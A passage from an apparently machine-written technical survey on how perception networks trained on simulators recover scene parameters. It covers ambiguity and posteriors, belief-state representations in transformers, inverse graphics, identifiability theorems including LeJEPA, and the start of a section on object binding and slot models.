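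A list of pedestrians creates an ambiguity of its own. Suppose the simulator's parameters include the distances of two identical figures, 5 and 25 metres. The lists (5, 25) and (25, 5) produce the same image. If the error compares the lists entry by entry, the best worst-case answer is (15, 15), which puts both pedestrians where there is nobody. With n identical pedestrians there are n! such lists. The fault lies in the way of measuring the error, and the remedy is to compare sets: match each estimated pedestrian to a real one in whichever way gives the smallest error, and score that. The answer (5, 25) is then perfect for either list. (Whether a network keeps the two figures apart internally is a separate matter.)

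Depth labels can be ambiguous even when the image is informative. Through a shop window, for example, the glass and the goods behind it are both visible along the same line of sight. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *One Scene, Two Depths*, collected 3,161 photographs of such scenes and marked two points in each. In 1,378 of them, the point with the nearer glass had the farther background. Standard depth networks output one number per pixel, so they can report only one surface, and which one varies between networks. In a simulator, the depth label records the surface where the renderer stops the ray, so a network that correctly reports the other surface scores badly.

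Noise enlarges the compatible set C(x), which then contains every setting that could have produced x with some permitted amount of noise. In the level camera example, with known height and flat ground, suppose the measured position of the feet can be off by up to one pixel. A reading of 75 pixels then means a distance between 19.7 and 20.3 metres, but a reading of 25 pixels means a distance between 57.7 and 62.5 metres. Beyond about 27 metres, this much noise alone makes it impossible to guarantee an error of at most half a metre.

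For realistic simulators, nobody can work out these sets by hand. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) give algorithms that estimate the sets' diameters from samples, and prove that the estimates converge to the true values under suitable sampling. They apply the algorithms to medical scans and satellite images, where an ambiguous measurement can lead a network to add realistic but false details. A developer of driving simulators could similarly render many settings and look for pairs whose images nearly coincide although their settings are far apart. If noise could turn both scenes in a pair into the same image, any network's error on at least one of them must be at least half the distance between their settings.

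### Why the right target is a distribution

A compatible set lists what is possible, but a planner also needs to know what is likely. Let p(s) be the probability with which the developers sample setting s. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each setting once the image is known, called the posterior:

p(s | x) = p(x | s) p(s) / p(x).

If the settings are discrete and there is no noise, p(x | s) is 1 inside the compatible set C(x) and 0 outside it. The posterior is then the original distribution, restricted to C(x) and rescaled. It depends on the developers' choices as well as the image. For example, if the simulator rarely places children, an ambiguous figure is more likely to be an adult.

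Suppose that, among the images with a 90-pixel figure, 80% show an adult at 20 metres and 20% a child at 10 metres, and that nothing else in the picture tells them apart. A network trained by least squares learns the answer a that minimises the average of (a − Z)². This average equals the variance of Z plus the squared gap between a and the mean of Z, so the best answer is the mean:

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 metres.

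A 90-pixel figure at 18 metres would be 1.62 metres tall, and this simulator contains nobody of that height. More training data only brings the network's estimate closer to 18 metres. Training on the absolute error instead would give the median, 20 metres, which leaves out the possibility of a child. Neither estimate shows the one in five chance that a child is 10 metres ahead, which is what matters for braking.

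The ambiguity is milder among adults. *MonoLoco* (Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi, 2019) calculates the distance error of a method that assumes everyone has the average height, H_mean. The error for a person of height H at distance d is d × |1 − H_mean/H|. If the assumed height is 1.715 metres, the method places a 1.78-metre man who is 20 metres away about 0.7 metres too close. *Perceiving Humans* (2020) builds on the same analysis and gives an expected error of about one metre for a pedestrian at 20 metres.

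Bertoni and colleagues' network outputs a distance μ and a spread b. For a true distance z, its training loss is

|1 − μ/z| / b + log(2b).

A large b reduces the penalty for a wrong distance but raises the second term, so the loss is lowest when b matches the typical relative error for that kind of input. The network therefore learns how ambiguous a figure is without labels for ambiguity. But a distribution with a single peak cannot represent a distance that could be 10 or 20 metres but not 15.

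Simulation-based inference, a name proposed in *The frontier of simulation-based inference* (2019), covers methods for estimating a simulator's parameters from observations when nobody can write down p(x | s) as a usable formula. Many recent methods train a network to output the entire posterior. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses a common version, neural posterior estimation, which works as follows:

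1. Sample a setting s from p(s).
2. Run the simulator to get an observation x.
3. Adjust the network so that the distribution q(s | x) it outputs gives a higher log-probability to the setting that was actually used.
4. Repeat for many samples.

The average log-probability is highest when the network reports its uncertainty accurately. In the example above, a network that gives the adult probability q scores 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 0.8. A network that is certain of the adult scores minus infinity on average. With enough samples and a flexible enough output distribution, the best result is therefore the true posterior, with as many peaks as the ambiguity requires. Several peaks are common in practice. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, notes that many settings of a robot simulator can generate the same movements. Training is slow, but the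 trained network then handles new observations quickly and without further simulation, as Deistler, Boelts and colleagues explain in *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025).

The posterior also limits how well a probe can score. Suppose distances in the test scenes have a standard deviation of 10 metres (a variance of 100), and every image leaves two possible distances, 10 metres apart, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The variance that remains after seeing an image is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 10² = 16, so no probe for distance can exceed an R² of 1 − 16/100 = 0.84, even on a network that extracts all the information in the image. A researcher who did not know this maximum might mistake a score of 0.84 for a flaw in the network.

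### Beliefs inside sequence models

The best evidence that networks represent such distributions internally, without being trained to output them, comes from models that predict sequences of symbols. The simulator in these experiments is a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The observer sees only the symbols and has to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state.

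*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at a random point in the cycle and sees a 1 has seen either the fixed 1 or a random bit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, since a random bit is 1 only half the time. The observer therefore assigns probability 2/3 to a random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. A second 1 rules out the fixed 0, so the observer then knows the position in the cycle for certain.

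Different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol. After "01" the observer is certain that a random bit comes next. After "10" the observer considers the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 equally likely. The chance of a 1 is one half in both cases, but the two beliefs differ about the symbols after that. One might expect a network trained only to predict the next symbol to merge them.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from such processes and fitted a linear map from the activations to the exact belief. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and the map recovered that pattern from the activations. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the pattern collapsed to a point. In a second process, many distinct beliefs gave the same next-symbol prediction, but the transformer still represented these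 beliefs differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between predictions. The distinctions were missing from the last layer, where they are no longer necessary for the output, but appeared when the researchers combined all layers.

Later work extends the finding to large language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs with R² values from 0.83 to 0.99. Overwriting the belief at the last ten positions moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implied. However, the researchers had selected processes with low randomness and distinctive patterns of belief,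 and could not settle whether the models use the beliefs for anything beyond predicting the next symbol. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hides an eight-state variable in readable text, which is closer to ordinary language. A model trained on that text held a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief.

A belief about many parameters at once could need a very large number of dimensions. Three independent parameters with ten values each have 1,000 combinations, but *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that separate beliefs about the three need only 27 dimensions, nine for each. It proposes that transformers store these beliefs in perpendicular parts of their activations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) finds a similar separation for two agents that influence each other. But *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when language models infer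 the mean and spread of a list of numbers, their beliefs lie on curved surfaces, which a single linear probe may describe badly.

It is unclear how much of this applies to perception models. A model trained to predict a sequence can lower its loss by keeping track of every possibility that affects the next symbol. But a network trained by least squares to estimate distance from single images gains nothing from doing so, because it can minimize its loss by outputting only the mean distance for each image.

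### Networks built to invert a renderer

Inverse graphics is the attempt to infer a renderer's inputs from the images it produces. In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) trained an encoder and a decoder on batches of images in which only one parameter varied, such as the lighting. They kept one entry of the encoder's output and replaced each of the others with its average over the batch, so that only the kept entry could encode the parameter that varied. In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, Yildirim and colleagues (2020) trained a network to infer the inputs of a 3D face renderer and compared its stages with recordings from face-selective areas of the macaque brain.

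Srivastava, Gutfreund and colleagues (2019), in *SimVAE*, argue that averaging parameters makes sense for graphics but not for every simulator. One of their simulators computes how an electrical circuit responds to different frequencies, given its resistance R, inductance L and capacitance C. Dividing R and L by any number and multiplying C by the same number leaves the response unchanged. If two equivalent circuits differ by a factor of four in this way, a circuit with their average L and C resonates 20% below their shared resonant frequency.

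SimVAE avoids averaging by measuring the error in the observation instead of the parameters. First, a generator network learns to imitate the simulator. Then an encoder learns to turn each observation into parameters from which the generator can reproduce it. The generator replaces the simulator because training requires tracing errors back through the function that produces the observation, which most simulators do not allow. Any member of the compatible set now minimizes the error, so training does not push the encoder toward a value between them.

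The encoder may therefore return parameters that reproduce the output but differ from the ones the simulator used. For the circuits, Srivastava and colleagues found little relation between the encoder's R, L and C and the original values. But the resonant frequency and quality factor, two combinations of these parameters that the response does determine, agreed with R² values of 0.99 and 0.97. Their polygon simulator gave a similar result because listing the four corners in several different orders produces the same outline. This ambiguity doesn't matter to a circuit designer who can use any equivalent circuit, but it matters for a car, because an encoder could report an adult at 20 metres when the figure is a child at 10 and still reproduce the image perfectly.

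Sampling can recover the different parameter settings that could explain an image, but it requires more computation for each image. *Bayesian Inverse Graphics for Few-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) repeatedly proposes settings for a renderer and keeps them in proportion to how well they explain the image. Its renderer cannot reproduce soft shadows and reflections exactly, so the method compares the real and rendered images using only neural network features that barely change between a photograph and its rendered copy.

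## Which training objectives provably recover unlabelled parameters?

If every image determines the simulator parameters that produced it, a developer who has those parameters as labels can train a network to output them. Most perception models are instead trained to name the object in an image, or to give similar representations to two views of one scene, without labels for parameters such as a pedestrian's position. An identifiability proof shows that, at every optimum of such an objective, the representation still determines the parameters up to a stated transformation. These proofs assume that different parameters always produce different images, so they don't cover a pedestrian hidden behind a van, who could be in several positions without changing the image.

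### Why images alone are not enough

Take two parameters, say a pedestrian's sideways position s₁ and distance s₂, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose they are independent and Gaussian, meaning that each follows a bell curve. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2).

The density depends only on how far the point (s₁, s₂) lies from the origin, so rotating the plane leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

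u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, u₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2,

and u₁ and u₂ are again independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Now imagine a second simulator that takes u₁ and u₂, rotates them back and runs the first simulator. It produces the same images equally often. A learner that sees only images, and knows only that the parameters are independent Gaussians, has no basis for choosing s over u, although u₁ is neither a position nor a distance.

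This rotation does little harm, because a linear probe on u₁ and u₂ would still recover both parameters. But the angle can also vary with distance from the origin. If each point turns about the origin by π times its distance, the plane winds into a spiral. Every circle around the origin still turns as a whole, so the density is unchanged, and a third simulator fits the images as well as the first two. A linear probe on the spiral coordinates would predict the original parameters with an R² of only about 0.01.

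Statisticians have long known that factor analysis, which explains data as weighted sums of hidden variables, cannot distinguish those variables from a rotation of them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that independent component analysis (ICA) removes this ambiguity if the hidden variables are independent and not Gaussian. That doesn't help with a simulator, because an image is not a weighted sum of the simulator's settings. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes a construction from a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen that shows why. The construction stretches each parameter until its distribution is Gaussian, rotates the parameters together, then undoes the stretching. The new parameters have the same distribution as the old ones, whatever it was, but each new parameter mixes the old ones.

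Hyvärinen and Pajunen also showed that independence alone does not identify the hidden variables. From any two variables x₁ and x₂, one can compute a quantity that is independent of x₁. One example is the percentile of x₂ among all observations with the same x₁, which is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever x₁ is. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that, if independence is the only test, any observed variable could therefore count as one of the hidden ones, even the brightness of a single pixel in an image. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues extended the negative result to the neural networks then used to separate the factors behind images. They showed that no unsupervised method is guaranteed to separate these factors without assumptions about both the model and the data.

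### Grades of recovery

Write h(s) = f(g(s)) for the representation as a function of the parameters. Identifiability theorems differ in how much they leave undetermined about h.

| Recovery up to | Form of h | Consequence for a pedestrian's distance |
|---|---|---|
| order and sign | hᵢ(s) = ± sⱼ | one output is the distance, possibly negated |
| order and rescaling | hᵢ(s) = ψ(sⱼ), with ψ invertible | one output is the distance on an unknown scale |
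| blocks | each group of outputs depends on one group of parameters | distance may mix with position, but not with the weather |
| a rotation | h(s) = Qs, where Q preserves lengths | a weighted sum of outputs gives the distance |
| a linear map | h(s) = As, with A invertible | the same, but lengths may change |
| any invertible map | no fixed form | some procedure recovers the distance |

The first five grades cannot be ranked in a single order, because isolating a parameter and making it linearly readable are separate properties. A network that stores the logarithm of the distance in one unit has isolated the distance, but a linear probe reads it imperfectly. Conversely, a linear probe can read every parameter from a rotated representation, even though that representation may isolate none of them. Linear recovery also needs few labels to complete. With ten parameters, eleven labelled scenes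 are normally enough to work out the whole map, including a constant offset.

A method needs structure beyond independence to reach any of the first five grades. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds: extra information such as a label, location or time; pairs of observations with and without an intervention; sparse dependence between variables; and image generators that add up contributions from separate blocks.

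Extra information can help a learner recover the parameters. Suppose we change the Gaussian example so that the distance has a variance of 4 on clear days and 1 in fog, while the sideways position always has a variance of 1. On clear days the rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂ have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. Only the original axes (or the same axes swapped or reversed) stay independent in both kinds of weather, so a learner that knows the weather can reject the 45-degree rotation. A simulator's user can easily supply this information by changing only the weather and rendering the street again.

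### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two views of the same scene and dissimilar ones to views of different scenes. In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues proved that this recovers the parameters up to a rotation or reflection if the parameters are spread evenly over a sphere and the second view's parameters scatter around the first's in a suitably uniform way. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, object that nobody can check the condition on the scatter without the true parameters. This is a serious problem for photographs, but less so for simulated images, because a developer can choose pairs that satisfy the condition.

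The theorem applies to the output of the network's last few layers, which practitioners usually discard after training. It also assumes that data is spread evenly, but real data tends to form clusters.

### Classification with cross-entropy

Clusters are the starting point for Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*. They prove that ordinary classification can recover parameters that no label mentions. Their assumptions about the data are strong:

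1. The parameters s form a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions.
2. Each class c has a centre v_c on that sphere, and all classes are equally common.
3. Within a class, points scatter around the centre with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·s), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster.
4. A continuous, one-to-one simulator turns s into the image.

The network computes a representation h(s), and its last layer converts the class scores w_c·h(s) into probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct class. By the theorem, h is linear at the optimum if the class centres do not all lie in one hyperplane, which requires at least d + 1 classes.

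The proof compares two ways of writing the same odds. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. The true log-odds of class a against class b are linear in the parameters by assumption 3, and the network's log-odds are linear in its representation because of its last layer. So, for every s and every pair of classes,

(w_a − w_b)·h(s) = κ (v_a − v_b)·s.

Suppose d = 2 and three class centres are spaced evenly around a circle. The log-odds of the first class against the second and third are κ(1.5s₁ − 0.87s₂) and κ(1.5s₁ + 0.87s₂). Their sum is 3κs₁ and their difference is about 1.73κs₂. A network that predicts the class probabilities exactly therefore encodes both parameters, s₁ and s₂, even though each training label named only one of three classes.

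A network that only had to answer correctly would need to retain much less information, as the obstacle-detecting networks showed. The network must retain more here because the classes overlap. Under assumption 3, any point can belong to any class, so the network has to output graded probabilities, which vary with every parameter. In many simulated datasets, however, the image determines the category. A rendered cube is a cube wherever it stands, so the true probabilities are 0 and 1, the log-odds are infinite, and the equation above no longer constrains h.

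On synthetic data that met the assumptions, with 100 classes and κ = 10, linear probes recovered five-dimensional parameters with an R² of 0.998. The score fell to 0.972 with ten dimensions and 0.821 with twenty. With five dimensions but much tighter clusters (κ = 50), which overlap less, it fell to 0.655. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that this drop occurs because too many samples around the cluster centres are nearly identical.

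They also trained classifiers on five families of small images, most of them rendered, and then decoded other parameters linearly. In Shapes3D, which shows simple objects in a coloured room, the correlation between predicted and true object size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a probe on the raw pixels. On real photographs of a robot arm from the MPI3D collection, the correlations for the object's two position parameters were 0.83 and 0.71, or roughly 0.69 and 0.50 as R². The theorem doesn't cover these datasets, so although linear decoding often works on them, the results don't show that the theorem explains why. The comparison with pixels also doesn't show how much training contributed, because Hermann and Lampinen found that a lot is already decodable from networks with random weights.

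### LeJEPA: two views and a Gaussian

The most detailed guarantee so far concerns LeJEPA, a training method that Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by matching the representations of related views rather than reconstructing pixels. A network could match them by giving every image the same representation. LeJEPA prevents this with a second loss term, SIGReg, which pushes the distribution of representations towards independent Gaussians of equal variance.

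Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider N independent Gaussian parameters with mean 0 and variance 1. The second view has parameters

s′ = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. With ρ = 0.9, a pedestrian who stands one standard deviation right of centre in the first view stands on average 0.9 right of centre in the second, with a spread of 0.44. The simulator renders both views, and the network minimises

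E‖h(s′) − h(s)‖², subject to h(s) having N independent Gaussian entries of variance 1.

Expanding the square gives 2N minus twice the sum of the correlations between each output in one view and the same output in the other. Because the constraint fixes the variances, minimising the squared distance between the two views' outputs is the same as maximising this sum.

**Why a curved feature scores worse.** Consider an output that is simply one parameter, s. Its correlation across views is ρ. Now consider a quadratic feature, s² − 1. Its expected value in the second view, given the first, is

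E[s′² − 1 | s] = ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(s² − 1),

so its correlation is ρ². The same pattern holds for the Hermite polynomials s, s² − 1, s³ − 3s and so on, where the polynomial of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ. Products of different parameters follow the same rule, so s₁s₂ counts as degree 2. With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature scores 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.73.

Every function of Gaussian parameters with finite variance is a sum of such polynomials, and polynomials of different degrees have zero correlation across views. If a share w₁ of an output's variance is linear, w₂ quadratic and so on, its correlation is therefore

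w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ,

with equality only if w₁ = 1. An output that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. The spiral coordinates from the earlier example contain almost no linear part and no quadratic part, so they score at most 0.73. A learner that sees single images cannot rule out the spiral, but one that sees pairs can.

At the optimum, every output is thus a weighted sum of the parameters. The constraint makes these sums uncorrelated and of equal variance, so h(s) = Qs, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The objective cannot determine Q, because rotating or reflecting the outputs changes neither the distances between views nor the Gaussian distribution. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, assuming some standard background results. They note that the proof needs only uncorrelated outputs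 of equal variance, so it also covers VICReg, an older method that constrains variances and covariances.

### Why the parameters have to be Gaussian

A second theorem gives a converse: among worlds with independent parameters, the same distribution in both views and additive noise, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which every optimum is linear. In the proof, the second view is the first a moment later, after the parameter has drifted under noise of constant strength. The feature that changes most slowly either always rises or always falls as the parameter increases, so the network preserves the parameter's order or reverses it. This feature is linear only if the slope of the parameter's log-density is also linear, which makes the log-density a downward parabola and the distribution Gaussian.

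Breaking this condition may reduce recovery only slightly. If a parameter follows a random walk between two fixed bounds and is uniformly distributed between them, its slowest feature is a sine function of the parameter, and a linear probe on that feature still reaches an R² of about 0.99. Klindt and colleagues ran tests with two parameters, varying the distribution from heavy-tailed through Gaussian to nearly uniform, and found that recovery was best with the Gaussian. SIGReg was much more robust to heavy tails than VICReg.

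Recovery depends on how the two views are related as much as on the parameter's distribution. Suppose a parameter changes sign between views whenever it lies within one standard deviation of zero, before the usual noise is added. It is still Gaussian in both views. But with ρ = 0.9, the linear feature's correlation between views drops to about 0.54, while the quadratic feature's stays at 0.81 because squaring removes the sign. The network then satisfies the training objective better by encoding the square. Klindt and colleagues mention transitions of this kind as a limit on their first theorem, though no continuous drift with constant noise could produce them.

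A more practical difficulty arises when parameters change at different speeds. In a driving video, fog density might have ρ = 0.99 between frames and a pedestrian's position ρ = 0.9. Since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, features of the fog up to degree 10 score higher than the pedestrian's position. If the constraint covers only variances and covariances, a network with two outputs scores best by encoding the fog density and a quadratic function of it, leaving out the pedestrian's position. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in an experiment. Avoiding it requires ρ for the fastest parameter to exceed ρ² for the slowest. A developer can arrange this by generating the pairs directly instead of taking neighbouring frames from a drive.

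### How much error an imperfect optimum allows

Real training only approaches the optimum. Let δ be the amount by which the matching loss exceeds its minimum for the representation's total variance, and ε the distance between the outputs' covariance matrix and the ideal one. With D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), a third theorem guarantees a rotation or reflection Q for which

E‖h(s) − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

The first term limits how curved the representation can be, and the second limits how far its linear part can be from a rotation. Suppose ρ = 0.9, ε = 0 and the loss is 1% above its minimum. The bound then allows an error of about 1% of the total variance with two parameters and about 26% with 2,048, because D grows with the number of parameters and the second term squares it. At the same relative loss, the guarantee is therefore much weaker for a detailed scene than for a simple one, even if the actual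 error is small.

In the experiments, the excess loss δ predicted the actual error much better than ε did. Some runs had nearly perfect covariances but recovered nothing, because SIGReg was weighted so heavily that the matching term had little effect.

### From synthetic data to an arm

Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem at scale by scrambling between 2 and 4,096 Gaussian parameters with a random invertible network. A linear probe on the scrambled data reached an R² of 0.73 to 0.78. After LeJEPA training, probes on the representation scored above 0.999 for every number of parameters up to 2,048. At 4,096 the score fell to 0.66, because each training step used a batch of 256 samples, too few to estimate 4,096 variances and their covariances. Increasing the batch to 1,024 samples raised the score to 0.9994.

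This experiment tests the objective under two favourable conditions that a perception model lacks. The encoder had the same architecture as the exact inverse of the scrambling network, and it was trained on new samples at every step.

The second experiment is closer to a perception model because it uses rendered images. The simulator draws a robot arm at 64 by 64 pixels, and the parameters are the angles of its two joints, a shoulder and a wrist. Klindt and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 100,000 image pairs. When they sampled the angles from a Gaussian and made pairs with the formula above, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and stayed there up to ρ = 0.99. The angles satisfied the theorem's conditions almost exactly, so the remaining 5% of the variance must come mostly from the network, its training or the limited number of images.

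They then took the pairs from recordings of a trained policy moving the arm towards targets. The frames in each pair were 1 to 64 steps apart.

| Steps between views | R² for reading the shoulder | R² for reading the wrist | R² for predicting the representation from both angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

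The last column never exceeded 0.5 at any spacing, so a linear function of the joint angles explained at most half of the variance in the representation. (A negative value means the prediction was worse than guessing the mean.) The middle columns show better results for someone who only wants to read the angles. At a spacing of 8 steps, a linear probe recovered both joint angles with an R² of about 0.8.

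Several conditions failed at once. The policy kept the wrist mostly near two positions, the shoulder often turned past a half circle, where its angle wraps round, and the wrist moved faster than the shoulder. When views were one step apart, each angle's correlation between views was at least 0.999, so linear and quadratic features scored almost the same. Klindt and colleagues also fitted the probes on training images but tested all encoders on Gaussian-sampled poses, so part of the shortfall may come from the change in poses. Even so, the same arm, renderer and network gave very different results depending on how the researchers chose the scenes. They recommend gathering training data by exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. For a driving simulator, this suggests sampling scenes directly rather than recording a competent driver.

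The remaining rotation is harmless for some uses. Rotation preserves distances, so a straight line between two representations corresponds to a straight line between two arm positions. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner chooses the same actions in either space if its objective depends only on quantities that rotation leaves unchanged. In their test, paths planned through the Gaussian-trained representation were about as direct as paths planned with the true angles, while those planned through the policy-trained representation took detours.

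### An unknown number of parameters

The theorems assume that the representation has exactly as many outputs as the simulator has parameters. In a test with eight true parameters and fewer outputs, the network kept as many independent combinations of the parameters as it had outputs and lost the rest, so four outputs gave an R² of about 0.5. All eight parameters had the same ρ in this test, so the matching loss did not favour any particular combination, and Klindt and colleagues leave open which ones survive. In a street scene, the lost combinations could include the pedestrian's position.

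Too many outputs did less damage. With up to 16 outputs for eight parameters, recovery stayed near 0.99 and the surplus outputs collapsed. With 32 or 64, some training runs lost a parameter. A developer can also estimate the true number without labels from the participation ratio

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of the representation along its principal directions. PR equals the number of outputs as long as there are no more outputs than parameters, and falls below it as soon as there is one too many. Whether this works in large models is unclear. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that when the representation has far more dimensions than the world has parameters, a uniform Gaussian shape does not determine which part of the representation carries them.

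### From a rotation to individual parameters

A rotation can also mix parameters that a user wants to keep separate. *SplitJEPA* (2026) shows that LeJEPA does not determine which directions describe what stays fixed between views and which describe what changes, but that sufficiently varied pairs of views make this division identifiable. *DSReg* (2026) aims to recover each parameter separately, up to order and sign.

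Nelson and colleagues propose the simpler remedy of applying ordinary linear ICA to the finished representation. They report that an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed code) followed by ICA separated the parameters in several benchmarks about as well as some of the best specialised methods. But linear ICA can undo a rotation only if the parameters are not Gaussian, and LeJEPA's exact guarantee requires Gaussian parameters, so ICA cannot complete the recovery where that guarantee holds. Differences in how fast the parameters change could help instead. Sprekeler and colleagues proved in 2014 that if independent parameters all change at different rates, one can extract them one by one, slowest first. According to Klindt and colleagues, that method accumulates errors and has worked for at most about six parameters. When a simulator is available, it is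 easier to use a few labelled scenes.

### What the theorems leave open

Independence is easy to impose when sampling from a simulator but rare outside one. Rain, for example, reduces the number of pedestrians and also darkens the whole image. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a disturbance depends on the parameters and affects several parts of the image at once. In its chest X-ray example, the disease is the parameter of interest and the depth of the patient's breath is the disturbance. Earlier proofs divide the observation into three parts and require them to be independent given the parameters. The patient's breath violates this requirement because it affects several parts together.

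The new proof treats the leftover dependence as a perturbation. If the perturbation is small compared with the gaps between certain characteristic values of the data, recovery is exact up to an arbitrary smooth invertible map. Separating the individual parameters still requires independence between them and a sparsity condition. For larger perturbations, the proof bounds the error. The bound grows with the leftover dependence and shrinks when changes in the parameters affect the image distribution more strongly. A linear probe could fail in either case.

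Training runs can agree with each other without recovering the simulator's parameters. Nelson and colleagues call a model statistically identifiable if every run that reaches the optimum produces the same representation, up to a simple transformation and a small error. They call it structurally identifiable if the representation also matches the parameters behind the data. Networks trained on streets where every pedestrian comes with a zebra crossing could all converge on the same stripe detector, and the model would then be statistically but not structurally identifiable.

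Their main theorem is that if all runs produce the same outputs, an inner layer is the same in all of them up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). Here L measures how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. The error is zero at L = 0 but rises steeply, and L = 0.01 already gives a factor of 0.14. Showing that the layer matches the true parameters also requires perfect reconstruction and a similar condition on the simulator. A street renderer is unlikely to meet that condition, because the same movement changes the image by different amounts at different distances. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving a pedestrian ten centimetres sideways shifts the figure by 20 pixels at a distance of 5 metres and by 2 pixels at 50.

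These results describe optima, and none guarantees that training finds one. In the LeJEPA experiments, recovery stayed low for hundreds or thousands of steps and then jumped to its final value, which Klindt and colleagues do not explain. Their theorem also covers only the version of the method that matches two representations directly. Many JEPAs pass one of them through another network, the predictor, which could in principle absorb a distortion in the representation. This did not happen in a test with eight parameters, where R² was 0.989 without a predictor and 0.988 with a nonlinear one.

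The theorems also assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) studies the number of samples needed by a related family of methods that uses extra information, such as a time or class label. Klindt and colleagues do not say how many samples LeJEPA needs.

The guarantees for classification and LeJEPA also assume that a fixed list of continuous numbers describes each scene. When a street can have zero to four pedestrians, the list varies in length and has no natural order, so this case requires guarantees about separate objects.

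## Does the representation divide a scene into separate objects?

A simulator stores each pedestrian as a separate entry. Suppose one person is walking at the left kerb and another is standing at the right kerb. The entries are

(left, walking), (right, standing).

In a second scene the two have changed roles:

(left, standing), (right, walking).

Suppose a layer has four units, which indicate whether anyone is on the left, anyone is on the right, anyone is walking and anyone is standing. All four are active in both scenes. Probes for these four facts would always be right, but no probe of this layer, however flexible, could identify which of the two people is walking. This is an example of the binding problem, in which a representation contains every property in a scene but not which properties belong to the same object.

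A probe study that uses only scenes with a single pedestrian cannot detect a failure of binding, because "someone is on the left" and "someone is walking" must then describe the same person. Not every task requires binding. If the same answer is acceptable for two scenes that differ only in which pedestrian is walking, the network does not need to tell them apart.

A network could solve the problem with one unit for each combination, such as "walking on the left". But with ten positions, five coat colours, three heights and two states of motion, it would need 300 units instead of 20. The simulator's own solution, a separate list of 20 units for each pedestrian, needs only 40 units for two people.

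Binding can also fail in people and in other kinds of model. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) mentions Balint's syndrome, in which patients still perceive features but cannot bind them into objects. It also mentions image generators that put sunglasses and a sun hat on both a dog and a cat when each animal should have had only one of the two.

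### How slots divide an image

Slot-based models reserve a separate group of activations, called a slot, for each object. Kabra, Zoran and colleagues (2021), in *SIMONe*, trained one on simulated videos without any labels for the objects. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns each frame into an 8 by 8 grid of feature lists.
2. A transformer exchanges information between all grid cells in all frames. Pooling then reduces the 64 cells to 16 slots per frame, and a second transformer processes the slots.
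3. Averaging each slot over time gives one description per object. Averaging over the slots gives one description per frame, which can hold the camera's viewpoint.
4. For every pixel, a decoder computes a colour and a score from each slot.
5. The scores become weights that add up to 1, and the model treats the pixel as a mixture of the slots' colours with these weights.
6. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the amount of information in the descriptions.

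The slots compete in step 5. If aₖ is the score of slot k at some pixel, its weight is

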